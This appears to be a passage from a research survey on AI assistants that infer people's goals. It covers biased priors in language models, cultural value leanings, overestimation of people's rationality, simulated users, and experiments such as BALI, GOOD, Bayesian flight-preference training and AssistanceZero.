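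### Recovering a model's prior

A designer could simply ask a model how common each goal is, but the answer may not match the probabilities that shape the model's other outputs. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, work backwards from those probabilities. They use many prompts that share the same possible answers. For each prompt, they divide each answer's probability by that of a reference answer, take the logarithm, and assume that

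log-ratio = prior + evidence in the prompt + noise

The prior is the same for every prompt, so if the prompts contain no evidence, averaging their log-ratios gives roughly the prior. Suppose three prompts say only that someone has walked into a kitchen, and the model's odds for oatmeal over a face mask are 50 to 1, 100 to 1 and 200 to 1. Averaging the logarithms gives a prior of 100 to 1.

The researchers first tried this with a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. They gave three small models random letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Random letters give no evidence for one shift over another, but each model clearly rated some shifts as more probable than others. Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability on a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher moves letters by three places. Llama 3.2 3B spread its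 probability more widely.

A further experiment used questions from a test of social bias that don't contain enough information to answer. Such a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is forgetful. The model can pick the stereotypical answer, the opposite one or "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for religion and disability, but the recovered priors were different. The religion prior put most of its probability on "unknown", and the rest leaned towards the stereotype. The disability prior put little on "unknown" and a lot on both of the other answers. An assistant with the religion prior would usually recognize that it should ask, while one with the disability prior would guess.

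When only the prior is biased, evidence can make up for it. If the assistant learns that the person in the kitchen is a man, and a stereotype lowers the prior of the face mask from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the assistant needs ten observations that favour the mask two to one, instead of seven.

Cheng and colleagues' method can check an assistant only on answers that somebody has listed, so it can't reveal a goal that the model never proposes. It also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words. The experiments avoided prompts that contain real evidence, and using the method on such prompts would require a separate estimate of how strong the evidence is.

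### Whose wishes look typical

Larger models consistently favour some values over others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 of them with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The people read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among replies that expressed different values. For example, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want comfort that draws on their faith, or a secular reply. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The models' replies in English nearly all favoured secular values over traditional ones, and self-expression over economic and physical security. These replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

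*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how far language models' advice differs from local opinion across countries. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. Two other language models rated the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with survey data from the same countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist. The individualist lean was strongest on marriage and women's careers, while advice on challenging a manager was slightly too deferential.

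These figures are rough. The two raters agreed only moderately, and a survey question about divorce stood in for opinions on arranged marriage. By design, a third of the prompts for Nigeria were in English and didn't name the country, so the models had no cue to adapt to it. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so advice that barely varied between countries could produce the same reversal.

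Models from Chinese companies also lean towards American values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that all 20 models it tested answered questionnaires on morals and values more like Americans than like Chinese people. Using a Chinese model, writing in Chinese or giving the model a Chinese identity made only a slight difference.

An assistant with this lean would tend to misread people who put family, faith or security first. If a woman in Lagos says her parents want her to stay near home, it may treat their wish as an obstacle to her goal even if pleasing them is part of that goal. She can correct it by saying so. Naming her country would probably also help, since it made all three models' advice more collectivist. That shift would be wrong for a Japanese user, though.

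However, a model that recommends independence to everyone can still correctly predict that many people won't choose it. Zhang and colleagues argue that models can express other values but don't do so by default. Asking a model what a particular person probably wants may therefore give a fairer prior than asking what they should do, though neither study tested this.

### The rationality assumption

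*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known bias in the likelihood, using almost 10,000 problems in which people had chosen between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with always picking the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with the real choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers came closer to what people do.

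In a second experiment, models judged how strongly a person's choice among groups of sweets suggested that they liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.97, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. This is reassuring if an assistant only has to match a human observer's conclusions. But a human observer can be wrong about what someone wants, and a person reviewing the assistant's guesses may find the same mistakes reasonable.

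Those models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering still maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise in the task. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested models in a game where the winner comes closest to a fraction of the average guess, and found that models expect more sophisticated opponents than human players do. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models respond more like people on questions of preference, though they often give rational answers on questions of belief. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a game about racing to develop AI, in which people's choices depended mainly on the opponent's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model for which the influences on its choices ranked in the same order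 as they did for people. Most of these tests had models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence about how they predict people.

The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predicted nearly 26 million responses by 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models, which haven't had this training, almost always predicted people better than the assistants built from them. The average difference was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The assistants also picked the human response less often, so their more uniform answers don't fully explain the difference.

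Overestimating people's rationality when inferring their goals does the most harm to those who often make mistakes. Suppose a shopper who avoids dairy overlooks it on the label in one purchase out of five, while a shopper with no restriction buys dairy half the time. Two assistants each start with even odds on which kind of shopper they are helping. One uses a mistake rate of 20 per cent for shoppers who avoid dairy, and the other uses 1 per cent.

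| Purchases | Containing dairy | Probability of "avoids dairy", expecting 20% slips | Probability of "avoids dairy", expecting 1% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 72% | 24% |
| 10 | 2 | 87% | 9% |
| 20 | 4 | 98% | 1% |

More evidence makes the second assistant more confident in the wrong goal. In the long run, it identifies the right goal only if the shopper makes mistakes in fewer than about 15 per cent of purchases.

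### Preferences that more choices don't reveal

A model can also miss a whole kind of preference. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, created simulated customers who divide a budget between two investments. Only one investment will pay out, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being the one. The customers differ in risk aversion and in disappointment aversion, which means giving extra weight to the worse outcome, up to 66 per cent instead of 50. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude saw up to 125 of a customer's past choices and then recommended how to divide 25 new budgets.

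For a typical customer, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5 per cent of the ideal after five choices and no better after 125. The risk aversion they implied moved towards the true value with more choices, but the disappointment aversion stayed near zero. Without any past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever would maximize the expected return. Claude learned both traits well, and Gemini did best with customers who were strongly disappointment-averse. Three standard statistical methods improved steadily with more data, so the choices contained the information that GPT-5 did not use.

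People who especially dread the worse outcome would get advice from GPT-5 that exposes them to it too often or protects them in the wrong way. A longer history wouldn't usually help. Real people would be even harder to learn from, because these customers always made the best choice for their preferences.

Shopping shows a similar gap. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, such as two jars of jam. The average model chose the premium product more than twice as often when the purchase was framed around enjoyment, such as a treat, as when it was framed as practical. People's choices shift in the same direction. An economic theory of human choice also predicts that framing a purchase around enjoyment makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model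 and framing showed both changes. A model that plays a shopper buying a treat may therefore choose the expensive jam for the wrong reasons, and mispredict what the shopper would do if the jam's price rose.

### Simulated people

Several methods use a language model to simulate the person, either to score what the person said or to train the assistant. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated people with 2,073 real participants in 29 tests of visual designs. The tests came from companies that wanted to know which version of a web page, an app or an illustration their audience preferred. The models received the same images and questions as the participants, along with descriptions of the audience.

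GPT-4.1 chose the same favourite as people in 53 per cent of the 78 tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance. Many tasks seem to have had only two or three options, so guessing would have matched people's favourite in perhaps 40 per cent. Describing the audience's age, education and personality in detail made no clear difference. The tests came from the platform of UXtweak, a company that has ties to the researchers and a commercial interest in research with real people. But Binz and colleagues, using very different data, similarly found that giving a model a participant's age, nationality, questionnaire results and other details hardly improved its predictions about that individual.

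The largest distortion came from simulating one person at a time:

| Who chose | Tasks where choices differed significantly from people's | Variety of choices (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | – | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1, given one description of the whole audience | 44% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1, given one person's description at a time | 91% | 0.28 |

Variety here is entropy divided by its maximum. In a choice between two designs, 0.86 corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28, and 0.28 to about 95 to 5. The simulated people mostly made the same choices even though their individual descriptions differed.

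A likelihood from such a simulation would count too heavily against the true goal of anyone who makes a less common choice. If 28 per cent of people with a certain goal choose the second design, but the simulation gives that choice 5 per cent, each such choice gives their true goal less than a fifth of the likelihood it should have. A simulation of the whole audience has the opposite effect. It makes people's preferences look weaker than they are, so the assistant learns too little from each choice.

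The simulated people were also too agreeable. Real participants sometimes disliked every option or didn't want to share information that a design asked for, while the simulated ones never openly disliked all the options. An assistant trained only on simulated users may therefore have little practice with users who reject all its guesses.

### When one model supplies every part

Bayes' rule can correct a bad prior because the likelihood adds separate information about the person. But if the same language model supplies both the prior and the likelihood, a gap in its training text can distort them in the same direction.

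In the kitchen example, suppose the model rarely connects oats and yoghurt with skin care, which lowers the prior of the face mask to 0.1 per cent. The model may also underestimate how often people making a mask do what this person is doing. If each observation then favours the mask by only 1.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the assistant needs 38 observations instead of ten to make the mask more likely than not. If the model gives the observations the same probability whether or not the person is making a mask, the ratio is 1 to 1 and no number of observations is enough.

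The way the assistant chooses questions makes the problem worse. When the mask's probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected information gain from asking whether the person will eat or drink the mixture falls from 0.08 bits to about 0.01, so the assistant is even less likely to ask the question that would expose its mistake. The model may also leave the mask out when it proposes new candidates. Asking the same model to check the candidates won't help much, because it will probably rate the breakfasts just as plausible.

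A clear statement such as "it's for my face" would still settle the matter. The danger is greatest when the assistant relies on indirect evidence and the person doesn't realize anything needs correcting. None of the experiments above traced one bias through every part of an inference method, so nobody has measured how much the errors add up in practice.

### What might reduce the bias

One simple remedy is to flatten the prior. Taking the square root of each goal's probability and rescaling raises the probability of a face mask from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent when there is only one other goal. Common goals then take some extra evidence or an extra question to identify. A flatter prior fitted people's guesses better in the game with lettered blocks. However, flattening doesn't change the order of the goals and can't restore one that is missing.

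Flattening can also help with the rationality assumption if it is done at the right point. The assistant that expected 1 per cent slips could take the square roots of the probabilities of both possible purchases and rescale them, which raises the expected slips to 9 per cent. That is enough for it to eventually reach the right conclusion about the forgetful shopper. Taking the square root of the final likelihoods without rescaling wouldn't work, because it weakens the evidence on both sides equally, so the assistant would still come to favour the wrong goal, only more slowly.

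Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt can bring in missing candidates. When they sampled four replies independently, only 15 per cent of sets included a reply with traditional values, and 30 per cent included one that stressed security. When they asked for four replies that represent diverse values, without naming any, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they can share the same biases. In the same study, a model learned people's differing preferences much better from varied replies by one model than from independent replies by 21 models, because the 21 leaned the same way. A mixture can help where models have different faults. Claude recovered the disappointment aversion that GPT-5 missed, so different answers from the two about a customer would be a useful warning.

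Data from real people address the cause more directly. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model with extra training on psychology experiments, and found that it predicted people's behavior better than its base model, even on tasks outside its training. The average improvement was 0.28 standard deviations. Assistant training therefore doesn't have to make predictions of people worse. Zhang and colleagues have released more than 233,000 preference comparisons by people in five countries. A prior fitted to such data would describe populations better, but people within each country differ so much that it would still be a poor guide to many individuals.

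The assistant can also show the person its candidate goals and let them reject or reword any of them. This adds information that doesn't come from the model, and a person can remove a wrong guess about their family or faith in seconds. How well this works depends on the options listed, though. Zhang and colleagues compare a narrow set of options to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. The person needs an easy way to answer "none of these", and some people will accept a plausible suggestion rather than explain what they had in mind.

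### Biases in a designer's list

A designer's list can have the same cultural gaps. Someone who has only ever eaten oats for breakfast may leave out the oat face mask, and a team in California may write goals that suit few people in Lagos. These omissions are also more severe, because a goal missing from a fixed list has a probability of exactly zero. Designers also built the rationality assumption into the noisily rational formula long before language models, and a badly chosen β causes the same trouble as a model that expects too few slips.

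The designer's biases are easier to find and repair than the language model's. Anyone can read a list of 20 goals and notice what is missing, and a designer can fit β to a few hundred recorded choices. A language model's prior is spread over countless sentences, so finding its gaps takes experiments like Cheng and colleagues'. Two design teams also tend to forget different things, whereas thousands of products may rely on the same few models and misread the same people.

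A list of goals changes only when somebody edits it, but the prior and likelihood from a language model can change whenever its developer releases a new version. The widening gap in the Qwen models suggests that an upgrade can make an assistant more capable but worse, relative to its base model, at predicting its users.

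## Experiments comparing open and fixed sets of goals

A designer's list of possible goals and a language model can both leave out what someone wants. Researchers could find out which does more harm by running the same assistant with and without the list. Ghose and colleagues came closest to this comparison with their cooking robot, which uses a method they named BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference).

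### A cooking robot with and without the recipes

The person and the robot take turns. The person opens with a first step and a loose preference, such as wanting something sweet and healthy. After each of the person's steps, a language model updates a list of possible dishes and scores how well each one fits. The robot then looks a few turns ahead. For every step it could take, it adds up how strongly each dish and each stated preference calls for that step:

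score(step) = sum over dishes of weight × pull of the dish + sum over preferences of weight × pull of the preference

A language model scores how well each step fits a possible goal or preference. Fetching oats scores high for fruit oatmeal, for example, and fruit scores higher than chocolate chips for "healthy". The robot adds the scores along each possible sequence of steps, carries out the first step of the best sequence, and plans again after the person's next move. A step that several dishes need scores well even when the robot can't tell which of those dishes the person wants.

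The robot asks a question when

H(goal) > C(t) × log(number of candidate goals)

Here H is the entropy of the robot's belief, and C(t) is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The logarithm is the maximum entropy for this number of goals, so the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of that maximum, exceeds C. Two equally likely dishes and twenty equally likely dishes both count as 100 per cent, so the robot is just as ready to interrupt in either case. The robot chooses a question only after deciding to ask, so the rule also does not account for whether any available question would help.

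To choose a question, the robot calculates the expected information gain but assumes that every answer is equally likely. This assumption can change which question it chooses. In the kitchen example with four equally likely goals, the question about a spoon gained 1 bit and the one about eating or drinking gained 0.81. If the robot treats yes and no as equally likely, the second question appears to gain 1.21 bits. The error happens to favour the question that would reveal the face mask, but it would equally favour a question about any other improbable goal.

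Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulation on 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. OpenAI's o3 generated 50 preferences, such as "warm" and "breakfast", and the researchers matched them to the recipes by hand. They found 967 pairs of preferences with at least one recipe in common, picked one of those recipes for each pair, and had a scripted cook follow it without error. The robot had to propose the possible dishes itself in the open case, while in the closed case it was given the list of 30.

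The experiments compared BALI with the earlier version of GOOD, which scores a conversation by role-play, and with a plain language model that picks the next step directly. The table shows each method's average number of mistaken steps and the share of steps at which its top guess was right.

| Method | Mistakes, open | Mistakes, closed | Right goal, open | Right goal, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
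| Plain model, Phi-4-mini | 13.09 | 6.20 | 56.4% | 53.5% |
| Plain model, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.40 | 6.21 | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 4.98 | 56.7% | 49.1% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 1.92 | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| BALI with questions, Phi-4-mini | 4.10 | 1.64 | 75.2% | 64.0% |

Knowing the list of possible goals cut mistakes by 46 to 63 per cent, depending on the method. But BALI without the list did about as well as GOOD with it, so the choice of method mattered about as much as the list. GOOD was at a disadvantage here because it ignores the person's actions, doesn't plan ahead, and relies on conversation, which provided only two stated preferences.

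Knowing how people cook the dishes helped too. One version of BALI had the list, a bank of ways to make each recipe, and a classifier trained on 300,000 sequences of actions. It made an average of 0.12 mistakes per interaction, and none when it could ask questions.

The closed case tests a fixed list under the best conditions, because the list always contains the right recipe. The experiment therefore measures what a robot loses by having to think of the goals itself, but not how it performs when the list is incomplete, which is the main reason for wanting an open set. If a robot whose list lacks the dish makes 12 mistakes, about as many as the plain models made without a list, then BALI with a fixed list would do worse on average than BALI without one only if the list missed the dish more than about 30 per cent of the time. If the robot makes 20 mistakes in such cases, the threshold falls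 to about 16 per cent. Both mistake counts are guesses, and running the simulation again with ten recipes deleted from the list would have measured the actual count.

All 30 recipes are also ordinary food that a language model will readily suggest. Nobody in the simulation was making a face mask.

### What counted as a correct guess

The list reduced mistakes in all five rows of the table but lowered accuracy in three of them. This is odd, because a robot choosing among 30 names should find the right one at least as often as a robot that has to invent them.

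The likely explanation is that the two cases used different standards for a correct guess. Ghose and colleagues define accuracy as the share of steps at which the robot correctly identifies the goal, but they give no rule for matching a free-text guess to a recipe. Suppose the cook is making pasta with red sauce and the robot guesses "pasta". A lenient rule would accept this in the open case, whereas a robot with the list would have to pick the right pasta recipe. It fits this explanation that BALI, without asking questions, had the right goal among its top three guesses 98 per cent of the time in the open case and 89 per cent in the closed case. Comparing accuracy between the two cases is therefore unreliable. Mistakes are a better measure because they are counted as extra steps relative to the same script in both cases.

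Two other results are hard to reconcile. When BALI could ask questions in the open case, its last wrong guess came on average 6 to 7 per cent of the way through the interaction. It should therefore have been right for at least 93 per cent of the steps, but its accuracy was 75 per cent with the small model and 79 per cent with the large one. Both results could be correct if the timing average left out interactions in which the robot never settled on the right dish.

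Asking questions helped the robot more with identifying the dish than with cooking. About two questions per interaction raised its accuracy in the open case by 18 percentage points but prevented fewer than one mistake. Many dishes share steps, so a robot that wrongly expects a parfait may still fetch the yoghurt that the person needs.

Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm with three people from their research group. In one trial, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly inferred from the answer that the goal was a salad. The person still marked one of its later steps, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. The robot spent 12 to 14 seconds computing before each step. These trials did not include a fixed list of goals for comparison.

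### Goal tracking in shopping, housework and coding

With the revised GOOD, Ma and colleagues instead tested whether an assistant does better if it writes down candidate goals at all. One of their baselines reads the whole conversation and the other reads only a summary. Neither has a fixed list, so both can consider any goal, but they never write down which goals they are considering.

The tests covered ten shoppers, ten users of a simulated household robot, ten Python tasks and five small repairs to existing software. One shopper, Zoe, is allergic to nuts and wants the ingredients for a light cake, ideally lemon drizzle. GPT-4o-mini played the users, with instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly, and also wrote the assistant's questions. Other language models judged the results.

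In each of the four sets of tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on the finished cart, robot actions or code. However, GOOD had seven versions with different models and settings, while each baseline had one. If only luck separated the nine set-ups, a version of GOOD would come top in a given set of tasks 78 per cent of the time, and in all four 37 per cent of the time.

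A smaller trial with human raters gives better evidence. The raters used the same instructions as the model judge and scored the results against each simulated user's profile:

| Method | Carts, people | Carts, model | Robot actions, people | Robot actions, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, pairwise comparison | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, simple prompt | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

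People preferred both versions of GOOD to the baseline, by a clear margin for the robot. Ma and colleagues also report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and model scores and cite them as support for using model judges. But each correlation is calculated from only three pairs of average scores. With so few, two unrelated sets of scores would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.85, positive or negative, about a third of the time. The model judge also scored the two versions of GOOD 28 points apart on robot actions, while people scored them almost equally.

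GOOD uses more compute per round because it makes more language model calls, and its conversations with the user usually last more rounds. Some of its advantage may come from these longer conversations. A comparison with a baseline instructed to ask as many questions would have tested this.

The cart scoring penalises forbidden items too lightly, a flaw that matters more for real shoppers. For Zoe, 40 per cent of the score depends on eight required ingredients, 20 per cent on having at least one useful extra such as salt or yoghurt, 10 per cent on having a luxury such as berries, and 30 per cent on avoiding forbidden items. One forbidden item cuts the score for that last part from 10 to 3. A cart that is perfect except for a bag of almonds scores 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10. A safe cart that lacks only a useful extra also scores 8. Ma and colleagues chose GOOD's thresholds by testing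 them on Zoe, who was also in the main test.

Ma and colleagues also scored interpretability, meaning how easily a judge can trace each action to the assistant's goals. GOOD did far better than the baselines, but the judge's instructions count the absence of visible goals as a failure. They acknowledge that this gap is by design. The score shows that GOOD displays its goals, which is useful to anyone who wants to correct them, but not that those goals caused its actions.

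### Exact inference about 624 travellers

Some tasks are small enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule to every possible goal. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a reduced version of the flight task from Lin and colleagues. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. For each feature, a traveller may have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or none. That makes 5⁴, or 625, combinations, or 624 without the traveller who has no preferences at all.

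In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller chose. The exact program starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely. It picked the right flight for new sets of options 58 per cent of the time after one choice and 81 per cent after five. Most language models barely improved. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. Guessing would score 33 per cent. Instructions to reason step by step didn't help, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

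Language models sometimes update better than this. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often start with a biased prior about a coin but then broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips. The flight task may have been harder because each choice mixes evidence about four preferences, while each coin flip is direct evidence about one unknown, the probability of heads.

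Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. One version learned from the traveller's actual choices. The other learned to imitate the exact program, including its wrong guesses. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with people and the program for comparison:

| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
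| Gemma, trained to imitate the program | 57% | 76% |
| Exact program | 58% | 81% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |

A model learns better from the program's wrong guesses than from right answers because, early in the task, the right answer often depends on preferences that the traveller hasn't yet revealed. The model can't learn to derive that answer from the evidence, whereas the program's guess follows from what the assistant has seen, even when it is wrong.

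The trained models also handled features outside their training, such as the number of checked bags, and did well on a similar task with hotels. In a simulated web shop, where customers might want a machine-washable shirt in a particular size, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54 per cent untrained to 73 per cent after it learned from the program. Training with a fixed set of goals therefore improved inference even in the shop, where the possible preferences were too many and too hard to specify for Qiu and colleagues to build an exact program.

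One test replaced the simulated travellers with 500 real people. The untrained models did well from the start, but they still did not improve with further choices. Real people have predictable tastes, such as preferring cheaper flights, and the models' predictions already reflected these tastes. This did not help with the simulated travellers, who were as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one.

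The exact program did much worse with people than with simulated travellers, and the models trained to imitate it did better than the program itself. The program's list of preferences was probably adequate for most people, but its other assumptions didn't suit them. It gave unusual tastes the same prior as common ones. It also checked only whether a set of preferences was compatible with each choice, so one careless pick could count decisively against the right set, and participants often chose flights that contradicted the preferences they had just stated.

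### What the trained models had learned

A model can imitate the program's recommendations without doing anything like Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the same versions of Gemma to check whether they were only imitating the program. They ran four increasingly demanding tests.

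In the first tests, which examined behaviour, the model trained to imitate the program agreed with it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the traveller's earlier choices made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires. When the imitating model disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice.

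Next, the researchers fitted simple formulas, known as probes, to predict the program's beliefs about the traveller from the numbers inside each model. The probes worked better on the imitator than on the other trained model, and hardly at all on the untrained one.

But a model may contain information that it never uses, so the researchers overwrote some of those internal numbers with averages from conversations in which the program was confident about one preference, such as low prices. If a model uses this information, its recommendation should then change exactly when the program's would. The imitator matched the program 77 per cent of the time and the model trained on correct answers 52 per cent, where chance is about 50.

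Finally, they extracted each model's beliefs and used ordinary code to choose the flight. This raised the imitator's agreement with the program from 84 to 86 per cent, and the other model's from 69 to 78 per cent. The imitator's recommendations had made nearly full use of its beliefs, so its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves. The other model's beliefs contained more information about the traveller than its recommendations reflected. Extracting such a model's beliefs and doing the arithmetic outside it is therefore part of the remedy. Qiu and colleagues also generally got better recommendations this way.

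Tsvilodub and colleagues observe that both trained models are more decisive than the program. The imitator gives its preferred flight an average probability of 74 per cent, compared with 46 per cent under the program's choice rule. That confidence seems less worrying given the earlier results, in which the imitator picked the right flight 76 per cent of the time after five choices. The model trained on correct answers is almost as confident, at 72 per cent, but was right only 61 per cent of the time. The two studies measured this slightly differently, but an assistant that uses its confidence to decide when to ask questions would probably do better with the imitator.

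### A goal space too large to list

The flight program can check every goal because there are only 624. Laidlaw and colleagues had more than 10^400 possible goals for their Minecraft assistant, AssistanceZero, so they trained a neural network to predict the goal piece by piece. For each of the 1,100 positions in the grid, the network gives the probability of each of ten types of block, including air. That takes 11,000 numbers, and the program never has to list complete houses. However, these numbers don't record which blocks should match. If a roof is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the network gives every roof block a 50 per cent chance of each. Once the player places the first roof block, the network can correct its predictions for the others.

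The assistant uses these predictions, along with a prediction of the player's next action, to search through possible sequences of moves. Separating prediction from action was important. Early in training, placing blocks usually lost points, so a standard method that learns both together by trial and error learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it contributed 7 per cent of the goal house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero.

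Training also required a simulated player, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Players trained only to maximize reward were far too good. One of these, based on noisy rationality, finished 79 per cent of a house within three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Players that only imitated recordings of five people were too slow, finishing about 9 per cent. A player that combined imitation with planning finished 26 per cent, and the researchers used this kind of player to train the final assistant.

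Real participants then built the same house several times. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

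An assistant can therefore give useful help even when its fixed space of goals is enormous, at least when the goals have a regular structure that a network can learn. But the participants were building houses that the researchers had chosen. Although the space also includes ships made of blocks, a network trained only on houses would probably give a ship a very low probability at first.

### Who plays the person

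These experiments differ in where the goals came from and who judged the help:

| Experiment | Source of the goals | Who acted as the person | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALI | 30 recipes, with preferences from o3 | A script | Extra steps and correct guesses |
| GOOD | Preset profiles | GPT-4o-mini | Mostly scores from language models |
| Flight task | All combinations of four preferences, and people's own tastes | A program, and 500 people | Match with the person's choice |
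| AssistanceZero | A collection of houses | A trained model, and real participants | Actions saved and participants' ratings |

A language model that simulates a person may behave much as an assistant built on a similar model predicts. If a third model judges the outcome, it may approve for the same reasons, and a mistake all three share won't lower the score. GOOD's main trials have the strongest form of this problem because the same model wrote both the questions and the replies.

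Shared assumptions can change which method scores higher. Suppose method A succeeds with 90 per cent of ordinary goals and 10 per cent of unusual ones, while method B succeeds with 80 and 60 per cent. If a language model writes the test goals and only 2 per cent are unusual, A scores 88 per cent and B scores 80. But if 20 per cent of real people's goals are unusual, A would succeed with 74 per cent of them and B with 76.

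Simulation doesn't always favour language models. The simulated travellers made the untrained models look worse than they were. In both cases, the result depends on how common each goal is among the test users, and few of these experiments compare this with how common the goal is among real people.

Fu and colleagues tested their joystick robot with human users instead of simulated ones, and HyperTrace was tested partly on real people's choices. But neither study ran the same method with a fixed list of goals for comparison.

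### The missing experiment

A direct test would need people who bring their own goals, including some that neither a designer nor a language model would readily think of. Each participant could write down what they plan to make in a well-stocked kitchen and seal the note before the assistant starts. A group of designers would write the fixed list of goals after seeing the kitchen but not the notes. A goal could count as unusual if hardly anyone else wrote it down.

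The researchers would then vary three parts of the assistant separately:

- **Candidates:** the designers' list, a language model's proposals, or both together.
- **Prior:** equal for every candidate, or estimated by a language model.
- **Likelihood:** the noisily rational formula, or a language model's predictions of what the person would do.

This gives 12 combinations. With 270 participants who have unusual goals, 90 would use each source of candidates. If one source led to the right goal half the time and another 70 per cent of the time, a standard statistical test would detect the difference in about four out of five such experiments. The experiment could also compare the priors and the likelihoods using the same participants.

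Pairing the noisily rational formula with goals proposed by a language model takes extra work, because the formula requires a value for each item under each goal and nobody will have prepared values for a new goal. If the model supplied the values, its assumptions would influence the part of the assistant that was meant to exclude them. People who haven't seen the sealed notes could supply these values instead.

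To test inference from actions alone, the researchers could record each person once and run the recording through all 12 versions, adding those values afterwards. This would be cheaper and would keep differences between participants from affecting the comparison. It wouldn't work for testing questions, because the questions would differ between versions and the person would have to answer them live.

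Independent readers would decide whether a guess matches the sealed note, using the same rule for every version and without knowing which version made the guess. That would avoid the problem with BALI's accuracy scores. The participants would judge whether the assistant had helped.

The researchers should also record whether the right goal was ever among the candidates, and how its probability changed. In GOOD's ranking test, accuracy fell from 100 to 33 per cent once the right answer could be missing, a cause of failure that a final score alone wouldn't reveal. If someone wants to put on a face mask and that goal never appears among the candidates, a better prior won't help. If the goal appears but stays at 1 per cent while the person walks to the bathroom mirror, changing the prior and the likelihood one at a time would show which is keeping its probability low.
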